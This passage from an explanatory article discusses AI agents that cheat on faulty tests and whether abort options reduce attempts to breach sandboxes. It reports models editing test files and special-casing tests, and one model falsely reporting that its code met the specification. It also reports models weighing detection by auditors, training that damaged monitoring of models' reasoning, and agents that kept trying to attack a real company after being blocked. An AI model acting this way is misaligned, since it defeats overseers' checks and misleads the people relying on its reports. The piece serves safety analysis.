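The same problem has affected models outside experiments designed to study it. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had exposed a model's written reasoning to the grading process in several training runs. This "substantially damaged" people's ability to monitor one line of models through their reasoning.

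Ozer and Nti's auditor notice, a single sentence in the instructions, had a milder version of this effect on two models without any training. When DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated, it considered detection in 18% of episodes without the notice and 53% with it. For Qwen3.7-Plus, the share rose from 17% to 62%. Neither model cheated significantly less with the notice. In one episode, Qwen edited the test file after reasoning that a human auditor would understand why.

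Reports after the fact were also unreliable. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed the faulty tests by adding special cases to its code, and in 53% of its episodes it reported that the code followed the specification. Kimi K3 also cheated in most of its episodes, but it always disclosed the special case at least partly in its reports. An operator who penalised disclosed cheating more heavily than undisclosed cheating would favour Gemini's behaviour over Kimi's.

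Developers can still penalise misconduct. Penalties based on what an agent did, such as changing a file without permission, leave less room for concealment than penalties based on what it wrote about its intentions. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend using separate signals for penalties and monitoring. Rewarding honest stopping also discourages concealment, because an agent can get the reward only by revealing the problem.

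### What an exit adds to a barrier

The main objection to sanctioned exits is that they depend on the agent's willingness to use them. A sandbox with no network connection restrains every agent, including one that would ignore an exit. Even the improved rate in ImpossibleBench would be inadequate as the only protection when many copies of an agent run. An exit is also useless against a criminal who directs an agent and does not intend to let it stop.

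Some models keep trying after being blocked. Anthropic tested how Claude Code's auto mode would have handled its incidents. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company once auto mode had blocked it, but Mythos 5 often tried similar actions, which auto mode also blocked.

The objection is correct, but it only shows that exits aren't enough on their own. An exit can lower the risk of a breach without strengthening the barriers, because fewer agents try to get past them. Suppose 100 agents are blocked, and each one that looks for another route makes a single attempt, with an independent 1% chance of getting through. If 54 try, as GPT-5's rate without the abort option would suggest, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 42%. If nine try, it is about 9%.

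An exit helps less if the agents that ignore it are also the most persistent. If each of the nine made six attempts, the total would be back to 54. It also helps less if the barrier has a flaw that any agent would find on its first attempt, because then a single agent is enough to breach it. An exit is most useful where agents stray because they have no acceptable way to finish, and where the barrier is good but imperfect.

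Fewer attempts also make monitoring easier, because a security team can investigate nine alarms more carefully than 54. If several agents report that they can't complete the same task, an engineer can also repair or withdraw it before thousands more agents run into the same block.
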